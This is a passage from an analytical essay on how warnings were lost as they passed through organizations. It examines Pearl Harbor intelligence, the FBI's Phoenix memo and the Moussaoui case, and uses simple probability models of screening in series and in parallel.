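In the December 2 message, Tokyo asked about the fleet's defenses for the first time. It asked whether there were observation balloons over Pearl Harbor and whether the warships had nets against mines. On December 6 the consulate answered that it saw no sign of balloon equipment and believed the battleships had no torpedo nets. It judged that there was "considerable opportunity left to take advantage for a surprise attack" on the harbor and nearby airfields. A second report that day listed the ships at anchor and added that the fleet did not seem to be flying any reconnaissance.

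Kahn's statement that no intercept ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor is therefore true only of the messages that the Americans had translated in time. These three come closest of any in the file to an outright warning. No official at any level discounted them, because none could read them until the attack was over. Washington had too few codebreakers and linguists, and a better-informed superior could have helped only if he had also known which untranslated messages to ask for.

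The lack of a translator also caused a delay on the morning of the attack. Tokyo had sent its embassy a long fourteen-part reply to the American proposals, followed by a separate instruction to deliver it at 1 p.m. Washington time on Sunday, December 7, which was 7:30 a.m. in Honolulu. The Navy decrypted the instruction before 7 a.m. in Washington, more than six hours before the attack, but had no Japanese translator on duty, so it sent the message to the Army. Kramer found the translation at about 10:20 and took it to Stark's office at about 10:30, less than three hours before the attack.

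General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, tried to warn the outposts as soon as he saw the message. Stark hesitated because he thought they were already alert and did not want to confuse them. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, so the officer in charge of sending the warning used a commercial cable, without telling Marshall about the problem. The warning reached the Army's signal officer in Hawaii at 11:45 a.m. local time, almost four hours after the first bombs. Hewitt called it speculative whether a translator on duty would have made the difference, which seems right given the failures that followed.

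### The Mori call and the radar plot

Two other items came from people in Hawaii who had no access to Magic. The first was a radio telephone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan. The FBI listened in and gave a transcript to Army and Navy intelligence on December 6. The caller in Japan asked about daily flights, especially by large planes, searchlights, and the number of ships in the harbor. The two also talked about flowers, which the investigators thought were a code.

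The Navy put the transcript aside for its Japanese linguists, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack. The Army moved faster, and that evening an assistant intelligence officer took the transcript to Short and his intelligence chief and told them that an FBI agent found it alarming. Both men thought the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious" and that the call was nothing to get excited about. In the Army Board's less charitable account, quoted in Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, Short could not work out what the call meant, and he "did nothing about it and went on to a party."

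An FBI agent and a junior officer recognized the call as a possible warning and delivered the transcript within hours to Short, the most senior soldier in Hawaii. He discounted it without knowing that Tokyo had repeatedly asked about ships in the harbor, which might have changed his mind. Officials in Washington knew about Tokyo's questions but didn't have the transcript. Forwarding it to them might have helped if somebody had connected it with the questions that night. Sending Tokyo's questions to Hawaii a few days earlier would have been a safer way to bring the two together.

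The Joint Committee thought the call pointed directly at Hawaii. However, the call did not mention an attack or a date, and talk about flowers is a weak basis for putting an army on alert. The call did justify reassessing all the intelligence together, but no one in Short's command had enough of it to do that.

The second item left even less time. At 7:02 on Sunday morning, two Army radar operators on Oahu began tracking unusual air activity heading for the island, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays the radar plot. The planes were more than 130 miles away. An officer assumed they were American and dismissed the report, and the first bombs fell at 7:55.

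The operators passed the contact up correctly, but the next tier discounted it. The system was new and had only a handful of stations, and Time reported that only a handful of men could run them. The officer also did not know that the Navy, on the same island, had sighted and attacked a Japanese submarine close to Pearl Harbor early that morning. The Navy had not told Short.

The contact was valuable evidence, but 53 minutes was too little time to prepare a full defense. Army fighters were on four hours' notice, and antiaircraft ammunition was some distance from the batteries. A prompt alarm would have got some pilots and gunners moving and perhaps saved many lives, but decisions made ten days earlier had already limited its use. After the attack, the radar unit plotted the planes back out to the north, which would have shown searchers where to look for the carriers. The Army and Navy failed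 to share this result too, and Kimmel said he did not get it for two days.

### Warnings on the way down

Kimmel and Short did receive warnings on November 27 that negotiations had stalled and that Japan might attack at any moment. The messages named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Marshall told Short to carry out reconnaissance but to avoid alarming civilians. Short knew that the Navy had taken over long-range reconnaissance, so he assumed the order was a mistake and replied with his plans against sabotage. He had his aircraft parked wing to wing so that his men could guard them more easily. Apparently nobody in the War Department noticed that his reply left out reconnaissance.

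Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, examined this exchange in the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995). He concluded that the commanders were apparently counting on Washington for a timely tactical warning if Hawaii became a target, while Washington believed its message had already made them more vigilant.

A better clue came in the first days of December, when Magic showed Tokyo ordering its diplomats to burn their codes. Nearly all the witnesses before the Joint Committee considered this the most important sign of imminent war received between November 27 and December 6. Bratton took the news to Miles and to General Leonard Gerow, the Army's chief war planner. Gerow opposed any further warning to the overseas commands, and Miles felt unable to overrule him. Bratton then found an ally in naval intelligence and persuaded Miles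 to send a short message on December 5, telling Short's intelligence chief to get the information from a Navy officer in Hawaii. The intelligence chief said he never received the message.

This story comes from the Army Board, which also accepted testimony that the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack later had reasons to doubt. That testimony concerned the "winds" message, a coded weather broadcast announcing war. Bratton's part in the story does not depend on the broadcast, but his account deserves some caution because it makes him look good.

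The Navy told Kimmel about the code burning four times between December 3 and 6. He did not tell Short, and later explained that he hadn't considered the news "of any vital importance." Short insisted that it would have affected him more than anything else and that he would have ordered a more serious alert. The Joint Committee called Kimmel's silence inexcusable. It also found evidence that Short had heard about the code burning from his own staff, though the committee's minority considered whether he had an open question. If he had heard, his claim that he would have ordered a more serious alert is hard to believe.

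Some officers further down the chain of command did not receive the warnings. Admiral John Newton had seen none of those sent since October when he left Pearl Harbor for Midway on December 5 with the carrier Lexington and a strong escort. He gave no special orders to prepare for war. Kimmel also failed to make sure that Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who was responsible for the Navy's patrol planes, knew of the November 27 warning.

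Bellinger should have been near the top of the list. In March 1941 he and General Frederick Martin, who commanded the Army's air force in Hawaii, had written a joint estimate that foresaw a fast raiding force attacking the fleet by air, with no prior warning from intelligence. Kimmel had written in February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. But *Critical Period*, from the Army Board's 1944 report, records Kimmel's testimony that no intelligence gave him reason to expect one and Martin's testimony that he saw no more danger than Short did. In the months after they wrote the estimate, Bellinger and Martin received almost nothing that would have prompted them to revisit it.

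### The verdicts

The Joint Committee held that the Army and Navy officers who handled Magic had a duty "to evaluate and disseminate the Magic in the form of estimates," and that they had failed to do so with the skill and imagination it deserved. For example, Washington told Kimmel only that codes were being burned and assumed he would draw the obvious conclusion, but he did not. The Committee therefore wanted future commanders to receive crucial intelligence along with Washington's best judgment of what it meant.

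Still, the Committee placed the "ultimate and direct responsibility" for the failure to meet the attack on the commands in Hawaii. Between them, Kimmel and Short had the warnings, the news that the Japanese were burning their codes, the reports that the Japanese carriers had dropped out of radio contact, the Mori call and, on the last morning, the submarine and the radar contact. The Committee doubted that more Magic would have changed what they did. But Kimmel did not see the Mori transcript and Short did not know about the carriers, so neither man had everything on the Committee's list.

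The Army Board had been harder on Washington. It argued that if the War Department could not safely share its information with Short, it was obliged to give him specific orders based on that information. Kimmel went further in his book, where he said he was appalled to learn what Washington had known and accused the Democratic majority on the Joint Committee of shielding the administration. NSA's *Certain Aspects of "Magic" in the Cryptological Background*, the longer review that contains Friedman's chapter, includes a reply by the Army historian Louis Morton, who wondered how much hindsight had shaped the measures Kimmel said he would have taken.

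Politics affected the inquiry, but the Republican dissent was narrower than one might expect. Senators Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson wrote the minority report. According to the NSA, they censured President Franklin Roosevelt but otherwise blamed much the same Washington officials as the majority did, and also found Kimmel and Short culpable. Frank Keefe, a Republican congressman, signed the majority report and added his own views. The Central Intelligence Group found nothing in the minority report or Keefe's additional views that materially altered the conclusions about intelligence.

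The commanders' families had asked for the men's higher ranks to be restored, and Dorn recommended against it. He spread the responsibility more widely than the Joint Committee had and noted that Washington never told the commanders about the orders to report the exact location of ships. But he thought they had enough intelligence to justify greater vigilance. They knew that war was close and that Japan favored surprise attacks, and Kimmel knew that the carriers were missing. Kimmel did not have enough planes to search the whole circle around Hawaii, but he could have sent out some and used cruisers and destroyers as pickets. Dorn thought this might not have revealed the Japanese fleet, but that a higher alert could have reduced the losses.

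### Which way the loss ran

Little of this fits the common reading. Bratton testified that everyone from the secretaries of state and war down to the chief of war plans "had the same picture." Their subordinates had not kept the decrypts from them. Even with this wider view, they did not see that Pearl Harbor would be attacked, for the reasons Wohlstetter gave. In several cases, junior people saw a reason for concern, and their superiors talked them out of it or blocked them.

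One episode comes closer to a warning lost in reporting. By the evening of December 6, the Navy had translated the first thirteen parts of the Japanese reply, but subordinates did not make sure that Marshall and Stark saw them at once. The Joint Committee criticized the subordinates for failing to grasp the urgency. The text still reached the White House and the secretary of the Navy that night. It rejected the American proposals and contained no hint of an attack on Hawaii.

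Most of the damaging losses occurred in the other direction, as information passed from Washington to the two commanders and from them to their own subordinates. The people who most needed the berthing messages were those who could move ships, launch patrols and bring up ammunition. The common reading is nearly backward for these messages, because they were highly relevant to decisions in Hawaii but had little local relevance in Washington, where an official following the negotiations had no harbor to defend.

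The Joint Committee recommended that any doubt about whether to inform an outpost "always be resolved in favor of supplying the information," with the source disguised by paraphrase where necessary. It also warned that careless paraphrase could change the meaning. Under this rule, Washington would have sent Hawaii the request to report ships by area, and that alone might have justified the rule. Applied evenly, the rule would also have sent Kimmel the reports about Manila, Panama and Seattle. Without an estimate, he would have faced the same pile of messages that Washington had failed to sort.

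## Sorting by local priorities: the FBI's handling of the Phoenix memo

In 1941 most of the damaging losses of intelligence happened near the top or on the way down, but the FBI lost the Phoenix memo of July 2001 on its way up. An agent in Arizona sent headquarters a theory about Osama bin Laden and aviation students. Two analysts there put it aside, and their managers apparently never read it. This case fits the common reading better than anything in the Pearl Harbor record, although neither analyst judged the memo worthless. Both meant to come back to it, which was sensible given their other work.

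The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Its investigators interviewed the people involved, gave most of them pseudonyms, and checked their memories against computer logs.

### A theory marked "routine"

Kenneth Williams, a special agent in Phoenix, had almost ten years' experience of terrorism cases, mostly involving a group unconnected with al-Qaeda. In the spring of 2000 he interviewed an aeronautical engineering student who had photographs of Bin Laden and wounded Chechen fighters on his apartment wall. The student told him that the US government and its forces were legitimate targets. In *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*, Hill (2002) told the congressional inquiry whose staff she directed that Williams had returned to terrorism work in May 2001 after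 a period on arson cases. Reading through his squad's files, he noticed that many of the people in them were studying aviation.

In a memo dated July 10, Williams described an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" at aviation schools in Arizona and suggested that Bin Laden might be sending students to the United States so that they could later work in civil aviation and attack it. The evidence was rather thin. Seven of the people were associates of the student with the photographs, and the FBI had opened only preliminary inquiries into them. Only two of the seven were learning to fly, although the memo said three. Williams had found nothing to connect several of the other people in the memo with the student.

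He worried that someone might learn how to sabotage an airliner or where to hide a bomb on one. He had in mind Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Scotland in 1988, not suicide pilots.

Williams recommended that headquarters compile a list of aviation schools, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and consider seeking access to visa information on people coming to study at such schools. He also recommended that field offices establish contact with the schools in their areas, and he asked for analysis and comments.

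FBI memos carried one of three markings. "Immediate" meant the recipient had to act promptly, "priority" meant the sender needed an answer within 24 hours, and "routine" meant the recipient could handle the memo in the normal course of business. Williams chose "routine" because he knew of no specific threat. He expected headquarters to take at least a couple of months, and he did not call to check.

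### From desk to desk

The Phoenix office did not upload the memo to the FBI's computer system until Friday, July 27, and it mailed the paper copies at about the same time. By then, 17 of the 63 days between the memo's date and the attacks had passed.

The FBI called a request for action a lead, and its system routed leads by case number. Williams had used the number of the student's case, which he had opened under a code for terrorist groups without their own code. The lead therefore went to a general folder instead of the Usama Bin Laden Unit. On July 30 an assistant assigned it to "Ellen," an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit. According to Hill, the assistant seems to have picked her because hers was the first name on the address list that wasn't a supervisor's.

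Ellen thought the memo belonged with the Bin Laden Unit, so she spoke to "Jane," an analyst there. Jane was busy and asked for a week. On August 7 they agreed that Jane would take it over, do some research and then decide what to do. Ellen closed the lead the same day with the note "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue," though nobody had acted on any of the four recommendations.

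Jane attached a sticky note to her paper copy of the memo with a short list of things to check. She also emailed the memo to "Lynn," an analyst in the Portland office who knew about one of the men in it, and asked her to reply "if anything strikes you." Lynn considered it a "piece of the puzzle" that did not affect her own work, and she did not reply. Jane had not returned to the memo by September 11.

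Williams had also sent the memo to New York for an expert opinion, because that office handled most of the FBI's Bin Laden investigations. But he marked that lead "read and clear," the equivalent of a courtesy copy. The electronic version never reached a particular agent, and a secretary closed the lead in March 2002, six months after the attacks. A paper copy reached "Jay," an agent on the Bin Laden squad, in August 2001, but he thought the theory was weak. As far as he knew, the terrorist cell in Arizona had been active in the 1980s, before al-Qaeda existed, and he considered the student's link to Bin Laden "tenuous, at best." He saw that the recommendations were for headquarters, so he left them to the staff there.

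### What the managers missed

The chiefs of both headquarters units were on the address list, but according to the 9/11 Commission, no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. The computer system did not notify staff of new documents. They had to check their folders for leads, and the memo appeared only in the folder of a person assigned a lead. Everyone else on the list had to search the system for their own names, which they rarely did because the software was so cumbersome. According to the system's logs, nobody at headquarters opened the memo without having been assigned a lead.

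One manager may have seen the memo. Jane told "Rob," the acting chief of the Bin Laden Unit, about it in August, and he agreed that she should do some research first. He said he never saw a copy, but she later told the Inspector General that she had handed it to him and that he had skimmed the synopsis.

A manager might not have known better. Senior officials knew the threat reports that summer were unprecedented in number and severity, but Jane was working on several of those threats herself, and most of the reports pointed to targets overseas. The most useful context was lower down, in other parts of the FBI. In 1998 the chief pilot of its Oklahoma City office had noticed large numbers of Middle Eastern men at local flight schools and speculated that light planes could spread chemical or biological agents. The same year, the FBI heard that another terrorist group might send students to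 an American flight school. Hill found that the people handling the Phoenix memo didn't know about these reports, which concerned other groups and were in other units' files.

More context could also make the memo look less important. The New York agents knew that people connected with al-Qaeda had trained at American flight schools. They believed Bin Laden needed pilots to move people and goods around Afghanistan, so to them another report of flight students had a likelihood ratio close to 1. They had some evidence against that explanation, since two of his pilots had attended al-Qaeda training camps. Even so, the office that knew the most about Bin Laden was among the least receptive to the memo, much as senior Israeli officers later were to Jericho Wall.

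### Why each choice made sense

Ellen's unit chief told the Inspector General that he reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day and relied on seven analysts to decide what mattered. He told Hill that about 100 pieces of mail arrived daily and that he could not keep up. By 2002 the counterterrorism division had 68,000 outstanding, unassigned leads, some from 1995, although staff may have dealt with many without recording it.

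The chief had also told his analysts to close leads promptly. Ellen had found the right person for the memo and saw no reason to keep a lead open in her own name while Jane did research that might take weeks. But closing the lead removed it from the list of unfinished work, so further progress on the memo depended on Jane's memory and a sticky note.

Jane and her colleagues dealt first with explicit threats, emergency applications for surveillance warrants and requests from senior officials. That summer her unit was following up the arrests of two al-Qaeda operatives in Bahrain and another would-be bomber elsewhere, as well as dozens of leads a day about the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. An agent's theory, which he had marked "routine," naturally came after these.

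Triage can lose an item without anybody rejecting it. Suppose an analyst can handle 20 items a day but receives 18 urgent and 5 routine ones. If she handles the urgent items first, she gets to only two of the routine ones and three are left over each day. After five working weeks, 75 items are waiting, and she has not judged any of them unimportant.

The memo needed review by a strategic analyst, who studies patterns across cases instead of supporting one investigation. The FBI had hired 36 such analysts for international terrorism in 1996, but only ten worked on counterterrorism by mid-2000. The only one assigned to Bin Laden moved to another unit in July 2001, and the FBI did not replace her. Jane could have sent the memo to the analytical division, but it had turned down earlier requests from her unit because it was short of staff.

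She also had doubts about its substance. The student's case involved Ibn Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya who, as far as she knew, had never taken orders from Bin Laden. Ellen worried about racial profiling, a concern Williams had expected. Hill criticized the analysts for discussing the legal problem among themselves instead of asking the FBI's lawyers.

The Inspector General concluded that nobody had broken the FBI's rules and that "critical systemic failings" had done more damage than any individual, but still faulted several employees. Jane should have sent the memo to the strategic analysts and to other agencies, Rob should have supervised her more closely, and Lynn and Jay should have replied. Ellen should have reassigned the lead instead of closing it, because closing it misrepresented its status.

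The Inspector General recommended that analysts consult their supervisors about priorities and stop closing leads just because they had passed them to someone else. The head of the section that included both units had already ordered, soon after the attacks, that leads go to supervisors. That makes somebody accountable for each lead, but one of those supervisors had more mail than he could read. Whether adding a reader helps depends on whether that person gives an item a second chance or is one more person who has to approve it.

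### Screening in series

Suppose a signal has to pass four tiers, each tier passes it on with probability 0.8, and their judgments are independent. The signal reaches the top with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, so the chain loses more than half the signals even though each tier passes on most of the signals it receives. In general, *n* tiers that each pass a signal with probability *p* deliver it with probability *p*^*n*.

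| Each tier passes | Delivered through 2 tiers | Through 4 tiers | Through 6 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

To deliver 90% of signals through four tiers, each tier has to pass about 97%.

Organizations accept these losses because a chain removes noise very well. If each tier passes 10% of the noise, four tiers pass one piece in 10,000. In the earlier example of 100,000 reports and 10 signals, the final reader gets about four signals and ten pieces of noise. A single tier would deliver eight signals mixed with 9,999 pieces of noise, which no official has time to read.

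In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of combining fallible judgments about investment projects. The same mathematics applies to reports. Suppose each of two screeners independently approves an item with probability *p*. In a hierarchy, both must approve it, so it passes with probability *p*². In a polyarchy, the second screener looks at whatever the first rejects, and either may approve it, so it passes with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). The table uses *p* = 0.8 for good items and *p* = 0.1, the false-alarm rate, for bad ones.

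| Arrangement | Good items passed | Bad items passed |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 10% |
| Two, both must approve | 64% | 1% |
| Two, either may approve | 96% | 19% |
| Four in series | 41% | 0.01% |
| Two separate pairs, both members of a pair must approve | 87% | 2% |

The two-screener arrangements differ only in how they treat items the screeners disagree on. In the example with 100,000 reports, the screeners disagree on 3.2 signals and about 18,000 pieces of noise. Letting either screener approve an item, rather than requiring both, therefore lets through about 5,600 more pieces of noise for each additional signal. At ten minutes apiece, that is roughly 940 hours of reading, or nearly half a working year. A warning that prevents an attack would easily justify that time, but a unit chief who can't get through today's mail doesn't have it.

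In the last row of the table, four screeners work as two separate pairs, and an item goes through if either pair approves it. This arrangement passes more good items and fewer bad ones than a single screener. Sah and Stiglitz showed that combining the two forms over enough levels could make screening as accurate as desired, with cost the only obstacle. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that hierarchies are nonetheless common partly because their upper levels review only what the lower levels have approved, which saves a great deal of work.

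Both papers assume that a screener passes on a verdict without the reasons for it. The FBI's system nearly worked this way, because staff could close a lead without recording what they had done. Ellen did leave a line of explanation, but Jane's questions about the memo were on the sticky note, which an investigator later misplaced.

### When the screeners think alike

The arithmetic changes if the readers all use the same criterion. If every reader passes on explicit threats and holds back theories, and 80% of signals are explicit threats, a chain of four readers delivers 80% of signals instead of 41%, because the later readers approve everything the first one does. But letting either of two readers approve a signal also delivers only 80%, down from 96%, because both reject the same signals.

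When readers share a criterion, a long chain therefore loses fewer warnings, but a second opinion is less useful. The losses also fall on one kind of warning. In this example, every explicit threat gets through and no theory does, however many readers there are, so a test that used only explicit threats would find no losses. Copies of one AI model working from the same instructions could behave much like this.

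At least four people read the Phoenix memo as part of their jobs, and any of them could have pressed for action. If each had independently had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was 0.7^4, or 24%. At 80% each, it would have been about one in 600. But their reasons for holding back overlapped. Jane, Lynn and Jay all told the Inspector General that the memo did not surprise them because Middle Eastern men were known to train in American aviation. A fifth reader from the same part of the FBI would probably have thought the same.

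One case can't prove this, and there is a simpler explanation. The evidence for the memo's theory was weak, and careful readers would agree on that even if each judged it independently. The mistake was to treat weak evidence as a reason to wait, when the memo was a request to look for more.

### Sending the question down

An agency can also keep such an item from being lost by telling its staff what to look for. CIA managers who came to the FBI after the attacks told the Inspector General that an intelligence agency should identify the gaps in its knowledge and communicate them to its staff as requirements. The FBI had set no requirements for sharing information it had collected, and its analysts decided what to share, and with whom, based on their own experience.

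The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, describes a method that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defenses that would deflect the attack or at least trigger an earlier warning.

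A good indicator is much more likely to appear if an attack is being planned than if it isn't. In the Commission's example of aircraft used as weapons, analysts who took the terrorists' point of view would soon have seen that the hard part was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. They could then have looked for suspected terrorists who were training to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did no such analysis and did not propose requiring agencies to look for these signs. The Commission concluded that these methods had not failed, since they "were not really tried."

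A requirement can have a large effect on a reporting chain whose tiers share a criterion for what to pass on, because it changes every tier at once. If each of four tiers has a 30% chance of passing on a theory about flight students, like the one in the Phoenix memo, the theory reaches the top 0.8% of the time. If a requirement raises each tier's chance to 90%, the theory reaches the top 66% of the time. The requirement would also let through more irrelevant reports about flight students, most of whom have nothing to do with terrorism.

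The Commission's example fits the Phoenix memo loosely, because most of Williams's subjects were studying engineering or maintenance, and an office looking for would-be jet pilots might have passed over them. The indicator fits Zacarias Moussaoui, the student whom agents arrested in Minnesota that August, much better. The first step is also hard to get right. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking but judged it "an option of last resort" because it would not free prisoners.

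The FBI had already asked about aviation students. In 1999, after a report that a terrorist organization other than al-Qaeda planned to send students for aviation training, headquarters asked 24 field offices to look out for them. Hill found that the offices did little or nothing. Several called to ask for guidance or to raise concerns about a law protecting student records. The immigration service never answered a request for data, and an analyst found more than 1,000 flight schools. In November 2000, headquarters told the offices that further investigation was "imprudent."

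The request had gone to the Phoenix terrorism squad, but Williams did not remember it. A former unit chief compared such work to drilling for oil, in which most wells are dry but one success justifies the effort. He said that field offices disliked these projects and that headquarters usually backed down when they complained. According to a footnote in the Inspector General's review, the FBI concluded in 2002 that the original report was probably fabricated. The field offices may therefore have had nothing to find, although they could hardly have known that without looking.

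A request for information can also be too vague. In April 2001 the FBI asked all its field offices for information on Sunni extremism but did not mention a possible threat inside the United States. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, believed that the FBI had told all 56 offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists. The 9/11 Commission reported that the FBI could find no record of such an order.

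### The millennium alert

The 9/11 Commission describes the last weeks of December 1999 as the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told CIA staff overseas to do "whatever is necessary" to disrupt Bin Laden's plans. The FBI, which normally shared almost no information, shared a great deal. Some intelligence reached local police departments and airport managers, who had not seen such material before.

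In late 1999, officials were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the year. Then Jordan arrested 16 terrorists who were planning bombings there, and on December 14 customs inspectors at Port Angeles, Washington, caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives in from Canada. His arrest was front-page news, and worried citizens flooded FBI offices with calls. But the threat reports of summer 2001 remained mostly secret. Senior officials were alarmed, but FBI field offices apparently noticed nothing unusual, and headquarters did little to change that.

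The alert does not seem to have led to Ressam's arrest. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, gave the alert some of the credit in his memoir. The Seattle Times' *Clarke book has errors about arrest of Ahmed Ressam* (2004) reports that Rice instead credited Diana Dean, the inspector who stopped him because something about him seemed wrong. According to UPI (2004), the agents who arrested him confirmed Rice's version. Mark Johnson, one of the inspectors, called the arrest "a cold hit" in the Peninsula Daily News' *Rice's testimony on 1999 terrorist arrest puts spotlight on Port Angeles again*.

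Their shift supervisor, Steve Campbell, gave the Peninsula Daily News a slightly different account. He said that the approaching millennium had put people on heightened alert and that he had recently received pictures of eight or ten suspected terrorists. Ressam was not among them. Dean became suspicious because Ressam hesitated over her questions and had taken an oddly roundabout route. The alert may have made the inspectors more attentive, but the pictures did not help.

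Much of the public vigilance also came after the arrest, so it cannot explain the arrest. The episode suggests that a widely known threat makes people report and share more, but it is weaker evidence that they find the right person. The effort also did not last. After the new year, counterterrorism again became the work of a few specialists.

### What prompt handling might have changed

The 9/11 Commission did not believe that distributing the Phoenix memo promptly and acting on its recommendations would have uncovered the plot, but it thought the FBI might then have taken Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

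The memo did contain one connection to the attacks. Hill reported that the FBI had come to believe that a man named in it had trained at an Arizona flight school with Hani Hanjour, who is thought to have flown the plane that hit the Pentagon. The FBI wanted to investigate the man in May 2001 but found he had left the country, and it apparently did not learn that he returned soon afterward. A survey of flight schools might eventually have found Hanjour's name, but before September 11 neither the police nor the intelligence agencies had any record that would have distinguished him from the other students.

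## Loss through rewriting: the Moussaoui case and the August 2001 brief

The Phoenix memo stalled, but nobody altered its text. The FBI's information about Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot in Minnesota, moved much faster. It reached the head of the CIA within eight days, and several agencies had a long written account within three weeks. But officials at FBI headquarters described the case in their own words as they passed it on, and investigators have compared the surviving drafts.

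### The agent's assessment and the teletype

On August 15, 2001, a flight school near Minneapolis told the FBI about an odd customer named Moussaoui. He was a French citizen with only about 50 hours of training in light aircraft. He had paid $8,300 in cash for simulator sessions on a Boeing 747-400, a course that normally attracts airline pilots, and said he wanted a "joy ride."

The case went to an agent whom the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls "Henry." He was a pilot, and he noticed that Moussaoui already knew how to use the mode control panel, which lets a computer fly the aircraft. People on a joy ride want to do the flying themselves, so the joy-ride explanation made little sense to Henry. Immigration agents arrested Moussaoui on August 16 for overstaying his permitted time in the country. After questioning Moussaoui's companion, Hussein al-Attas, Henry was certain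 that Moussaoui meant to use an aircraft for destruction. Henry told investigators this after the attacks, but he had put much the same view in writing beforehand.

By early September the FBI planned to deport Moussaoui to France, where the police could search the laptop he would not let agents examine. Henry worried that the French might then release him, and he wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to know about the case. He drafted a seven-page memo. In a "threat assessment" at the end, he wrote that the Minneapolis office believed Moussaoui, al-Attas and others not yet known were "preparing to seize a Boeing 747-400 in commission of a terrorist act."

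"Martin," the headquarters supervisor on the case, told Minneapolis not to give the memo to the FAA, because he was sending all the agencies a teletype that day. His 11-page message of September 4 went to the CIA, the FAA, the State Department, the immigration and customs services and the Secret Service, among others. It covered the flight training, the cash and a French description of Moussaoui as potentially very dangerous. He left out the threat assessment and Moussaoui's skill with the mode control panel.

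According to the 9/11 Commission, he also included a comment from the FAA that Middle Easterners often attended flight schools in the United States. That was true, but it did not address what had alarmed the school, which was that a student with 50 hours in light aircraft was paying cash to practice on a jumbo jet. Very few people did that, so the number of Middle Easterners at flight schools was no reason to be less concerned about him.

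Martin told the Inspector General that he had included what the facts supported, and that Minneapolis had only a "gut feeling" about a hijacking. His unit chief, "Don," said that the FBI was a "case driven, fact specific" agency that did not ordinarily speculate in teletypes. This is a reasonable position, since people can start to treat an agent's guess as fact once it has been repeated. But Henry's conclusion depended on knowing how pilots behave, and most of the recipients were not pilots. Without the detail about the control panel, they could not have reached the same conclusion themselves.

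The omission may not have changed much. The FAA's representative at FBI headquarters already had Henry's earlier 26-page account. On September 5 Henry took the teletype to the FAA's Minneapolis office and explained the threat in person, but the Commission found no sign that the FAA did anything in response. The CIA had reached a similar conclusion on its own, and its August 24 cable to London and Paris described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker." The teletype mattered most to recipients such as the Customs Service, which apparently had no other account of the case.

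### What the lawyers heard

While Moussaoui was in custody, Minneapolis tried to get a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This required probable cause to believe that he was an agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. The French had linked him to Ibn Khattab's rebels in Chechnya, and Minneapolis argued that Khattab was in turn linked to Bin Laden. Martin edited the office's six-page request:

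| Minneapolis's wording | Martin's wording |
|---|---|
| Moussaoui is "preparing himself to fight" | He and al-Attas "train together in defensive tactics" |
| He had "no convincing explanation" for his money | He "would not explain" it, later changed to "did not give a logical explanation" |
| A man in France called him "the dangerous one" | The man described him "as being dangerous" |

Martin also removed the passage on Khattab and Bin Laden and promised to restore the foreign-power material once a lawyer accepted the argument. Henry thought the edits would make the request fail. The Inspector General found that most of them were stylistic and that Martin, who had sent them to Minneapolis for comment, was not trying to sabotage the case, although some did make the request slightly less persuasive.

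The request never reached the court, so the wording hardly mattered. Martin consulted four FBI lawyers in turn and briefed each orally. He had the Minneapolis documents but gave them to none of the four. He told them at the outset that he thought the evidence was too weak, and he did not mention Moussaoui's recent trip to Pakistan or al-Attas's statements about his radical beliefs. None of the lawyers asked for documents, and two did not believe that any existed. One recalled asking whether anyone was sending people to the United States for flight training and being told no, although an analyst at that meeting had printed out the Phoenix memo five days earlier.

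The lawyers' advice also changed on its way back to Minneapolis. Martin reported that Moussaoui had to be an "integral part" of a terrorist organization. The law required only that he be working for it or on its behalf, and the senior lawyer, Spike Bowman, denied having said anything stricter.

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called this kind of loss uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can't easily check them and has to decide how far to trust the person who made them. March and Simon did not consider this a malfunction. An organization would get nothing done if everyone went back to the raw material. But it gives a good deal of influence to whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion, because everyone further along works from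 that version. Martin had that influence in this case, although his superiors and the lawyers formally made the decisions.

The full documents might not have led to a warrant. One of the lawyers said that reading Henry's long account would not have changed her opinion, and the Inspector General could not determine whether any of the lawyers would have advised differently. The legal test was narrow, and much of what Martin left out made Moussaoui look dangerous without tying him closely to a particular group.

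The teletype had the opposite defect, because it passed on the evidence without the inference. Readers of the Magic decrypts in 1941 had also received evidence without inference. Readers who get only the facts don't learn what an agency's experts have noticed, but they also need those facts to tell whether a conclusion was careful or hasty.

### Two versions of the August brief

Earlier that summer, President George W. Bush had asked his CIA briefers several times whether any of the current threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered with an article in the President's Daily Brief of August 6, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." It was the 36th item of the year on Bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

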